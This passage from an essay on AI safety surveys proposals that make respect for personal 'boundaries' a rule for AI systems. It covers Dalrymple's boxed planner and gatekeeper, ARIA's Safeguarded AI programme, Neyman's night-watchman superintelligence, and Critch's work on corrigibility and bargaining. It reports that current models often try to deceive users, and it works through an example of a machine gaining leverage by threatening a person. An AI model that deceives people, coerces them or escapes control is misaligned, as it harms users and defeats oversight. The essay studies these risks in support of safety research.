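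A footnote is relevant to whether the machine should avoid committing violations itself or minimise violations by anyone. For a fixed period after deployment, while the system builds infrastructure on a planetary scale, only the effect of its own actions on the features would count. This makes sense because a new system can't immediately stop all human violence. But it isn't yet a side constraint. Reading Ann's mind would still count as an improvement, since it reduces the number of violations from five to one. To protect her, the score would have to count the harm the machine does without subtracting the harm it prevents.

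In August 2023 Dalrymple said that this approach could work without AI systems ever valuing humans as ends in themselves. People would keep the superhuman planner in a box and take out only plans that cover limited tasks and verifiably respect human boundaries. The planner wouldn't need a reason to follow the rule, because people would discard any plan that broke it. The approach depends on everyone who has a powerful planner keeping it in a box.

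### What became of the plan

By March 2024, Dalrymple considered the Open Agency Architecture post largely outdated and referred readers to his programme thesis for Safeguarded AI. That November, ARIA (2024) quoted his hope that world models and mathematical proofs could give AI systems safety assurances like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme also aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, a verifiable check like the one in his earlier plan.

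The programme has since changed direction. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Open availability undermines the original plan, because people can run an openly available model without a gatekeeper.

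The £59 million programme, which ends in late 2027, now builds tools for AI agents to write and check proofs on a large scale. It moved £18 million to this work from training specialised AI models. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

Ammann's thesis doesn't include boundaries around people. It does include plans for specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is the kind of comparison Dalrymple's definition of piercing needs. The tools might therefore express a boundary rule one day, if someone supplied the model of the person. Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI system against a formal boundary around a person. ConLeash, which detects when an AI agent exceeds a user's permission, tests a much simpler limit, since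 a computer already keeps files in separate folders. Because verified software makes computers harder to break into, the programme has ended up closer to Lakin's idea of strengthening boundaries than to a night watchman.

Dalrymple's own views have changed even more. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a 2026 dialogue with an interviewer called Vals, he says that AI development will probably lead to systems that can end the most dangerous period in a broadly acceptable way. His main reason is that language models learn a good deal from human writing about what it means to be good, and that he expects further reflection to improve them. He puts the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considers unacceptable.

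He also calls optimising single-dimensional measures of the world "essentially, the root of all evil". His 2022 night watchman would have optimised such a measure by maximising the score of the worst-off citizen. He now calls the idea of non-overlapping individuals a useful approximation, and says that value and meaning come from the overlap between systems. He still holds the moral idea behind boundaries, since he expects independent minds to agree on principles of non-coercion, but he no longer relies on a formal definition of boundaries to make AI safe.

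Gabriel Alfour, who debated Dalrymple in *Dialogue* (2026), doubts that anyone has discovered a natural concept of goodness, and says that current models regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agrees that models often try to deceive users, and would require the models to use formal verification tools in critical systems. He also agrees that a singleton, a single system in control of the world, would be bad, though he doesn't expect one to emerge.

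A machine with good judgement could handle cases that a definition misses, including the one in which everyone starves. But nobody can yet prove that a machine has good judgement, and when a machine deceives people in ordinary work, they have reason to want limits they can check.

### Neyman's night watchman

In July 2025, Eric Neyman proposed a different form of the night-watchman idea in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. Leading powers such as the United States and China would jointly build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep the peace. Neyman developed the idea independently of Dalrymple and took the name from Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

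Neyman's system would mostly protect countries. It would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave individual murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia to stop and, if that failed, destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. It would also have to watch for hidden threats and prevent the training of rival superintelligences that it couldn't trust. Nobody could shut the system down or change its aims except by a procedure agreed in advance, which Neyman thinks should require a consensus of the major powers.

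Protecting countries is far easier to specify than protecting people, since maps already show borders and armies are hard to hide. But some cases are still hard. Commenters asked what the system should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a persecuted minority tried to secede. If the rule protects the state's boundary, outsiders may not help the minority, but if it protects each person's boundary, they may have to. Neyman expects governments to settle some cases by explicit compromise, and he accepts that China might insist on an exception for Taiwan.

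Others objected that a global monopoly on force is dangerously close to global authoritarianism. Neyman suggests variants, including American and Chinese systems that oversee different regions, or separate systems that check one another. His main proposal assumes that people already know how to build a superintelligence they can trust, so it addresses what rule to give the system, not how to make the system follow it. If people don't fully trust AI systems, he suggests a more conventional treaty, under which countries would build stronger systems gradually and could verify one another's training procedures.

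### Why a more capable mind might respect boundaries

Critch hopes people won't have to impose the rule from outside, because he suspects that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a shared norm among parties who can all observe those boundaries. According to Lakin's compilation, he also thinks the principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to carry over across species and scales of organisation.

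In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch extends this to beings that can never meet. *Acausal* reasoning means taking account of others you can't affect or communicate with by working out how they would reason about you. Two such beings could try to simulate each other, but each simulation would have to contain the other, without end. Critch suggests that they could avoid this by writing arguments or proofs about each other instead. He thinks that values about respecting boundaries are "probably pretty normal" among beings that reason this way, though he says that a complete answer is beyond him.

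Critch's later *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) describes how strangers might converge on a norm. Two people who have agreed to meet in Paris, but not where or when, may both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon because each expects the other to do so. Critch asks how very diverse civilisations would answer a moral question if they were all trying to give the same answer. He expects them to converge fairly naturally on an answer to "Is lying bad?"

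Suppose they also converged on "Crossing boundaries is bad". On Critch's account, "bad" means only that something counts against an act, and convergence doesn't make an answer true. A machine could fully accept the norm and still read Ann's mind to save five people, or for a less admirable purpose it considered important enough. The argument supports a consideration to weigh against others, which is much weaker than a side constraint.

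A commenter on Critch's post about acausal reasoning suggested that people respect boundaries because those who break through them meet resistance that hurts them. This doesn't explain every case, since many people are considerate to those who can't fight back. But to the extent that it's true, the norm will be weakest where people need it most, in dealings with a machine that has nothing to fear from them. Being able to observe a boundary makes a norm possible but doesn't give the stronger party a reason to keep it. Humans, for example, easily recognise the boundaries of chickens but kill billions of chickens every year.

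Critch's use of boundaries for *corrigibility*, a machine's willingness to accept correction, may help here. In a passage quoted in Lakin's compilation, Critch says an AI system must respect a boundary around a person's ability to decide whether to correct it. The system must not interfere with the person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that diminishes this ability. If the system respected even this one boundary, people could notice when it started to disregard other boundaries and correct it. They would still need a way to make it respect this one.

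### Boundaries as the fallback in bargaining

Critch first introduced boundaries to fill a gap in bargaining theory. What two parties agree on depends on their *disagreement point*, which is what each will get if the talks fail. John Nash's solution chooses the agreement that maximises

$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B),$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are what the parties get from the agreement and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are what they get without it.

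Suppose Ann and a machine can earn £100 together, each cares only about their own money, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The formula gives them £50 each. Now the machine threatens to do £40 of damage to Ann's home, at no cost to itself, if she refuses its terms. This lowers $d_A$ to −40, and Ann's share falls to £30. If it threatens £100 of damage, she gets nothing. The machine gains from these threats without carrying them out.

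The disagreement point therefore has to be safe from what happens during the talks. Critch's example is a home, where people can go and mind their own business if they don't like an offer. If the parties respect each other's boundaries, $d_A$ stays at 0, so threats are useless. A boundary also sets the zero point of a utility scale. Utility theory alone doesn't, because adding a constant to all of someone's utilities leaves their choices unchanged.

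A commenter on Neyman's proposal raises the same problem for countries. Countries can currently go to war as a last resort when negotiations fail, so a night watchman that banned war would have to determine what happens instead. Existing property rights might serve as the fallback on Earth, but there is no obvious fallback in space, where nobody owns anything yet.

This gives parties who need each other a good reason to respect boundaries, since both can plan and trade more easily without threats. It gives less reason to a machine that can earn the £100 without Ann or take it from her. Bargaining is worthwhile for that machine only if something already stops it from crossing her boundary.

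Cederborg objects that some people accept no common fallback. He imagines a man, Gregg, who believes that any powerful AI system has a moral duty to punish heretics as severely as possible. Suppose another person holds the same belief but considers Gregg the heretic. If the system punishes neither of them, both object. If it punishes only one, that person objects, and both also reject punishing everyone. No outcome is acceptable to both, so not all of humanity would agree to a boundary-based fallback. If one person in a million thinks like Gregg, that is about 8,000 people. Asking them to choose without knowing who they will be doesn't help unless it also changes what they believe.

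Cederborg makes the same objection to Dalrymple's proposal for negotiating what an AI system may do, which would permit only actions that leave everyone at least as well off as if the system didn't exist. In Cederborg's example, Gregg considers any AI system that spares heretics worse than no system. His opponent agrees but disputes who the heretics are, so every possible action is unacceptable to at least one of them.

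The objection defeats any fallback that needs unanimous consent. But a disagreement point is what happens when people fail to agree, so it doesn't usually need consent. Critch also wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. If the fallback depends only on what happens to each person's own body and mind, Gregg loses nothing when his opponent goes unpunished, however strongly he feels about it. He would have to live with the fallback whether or not he accepts it, as he does with laws against assault, and somebody would have to enforce it against him.
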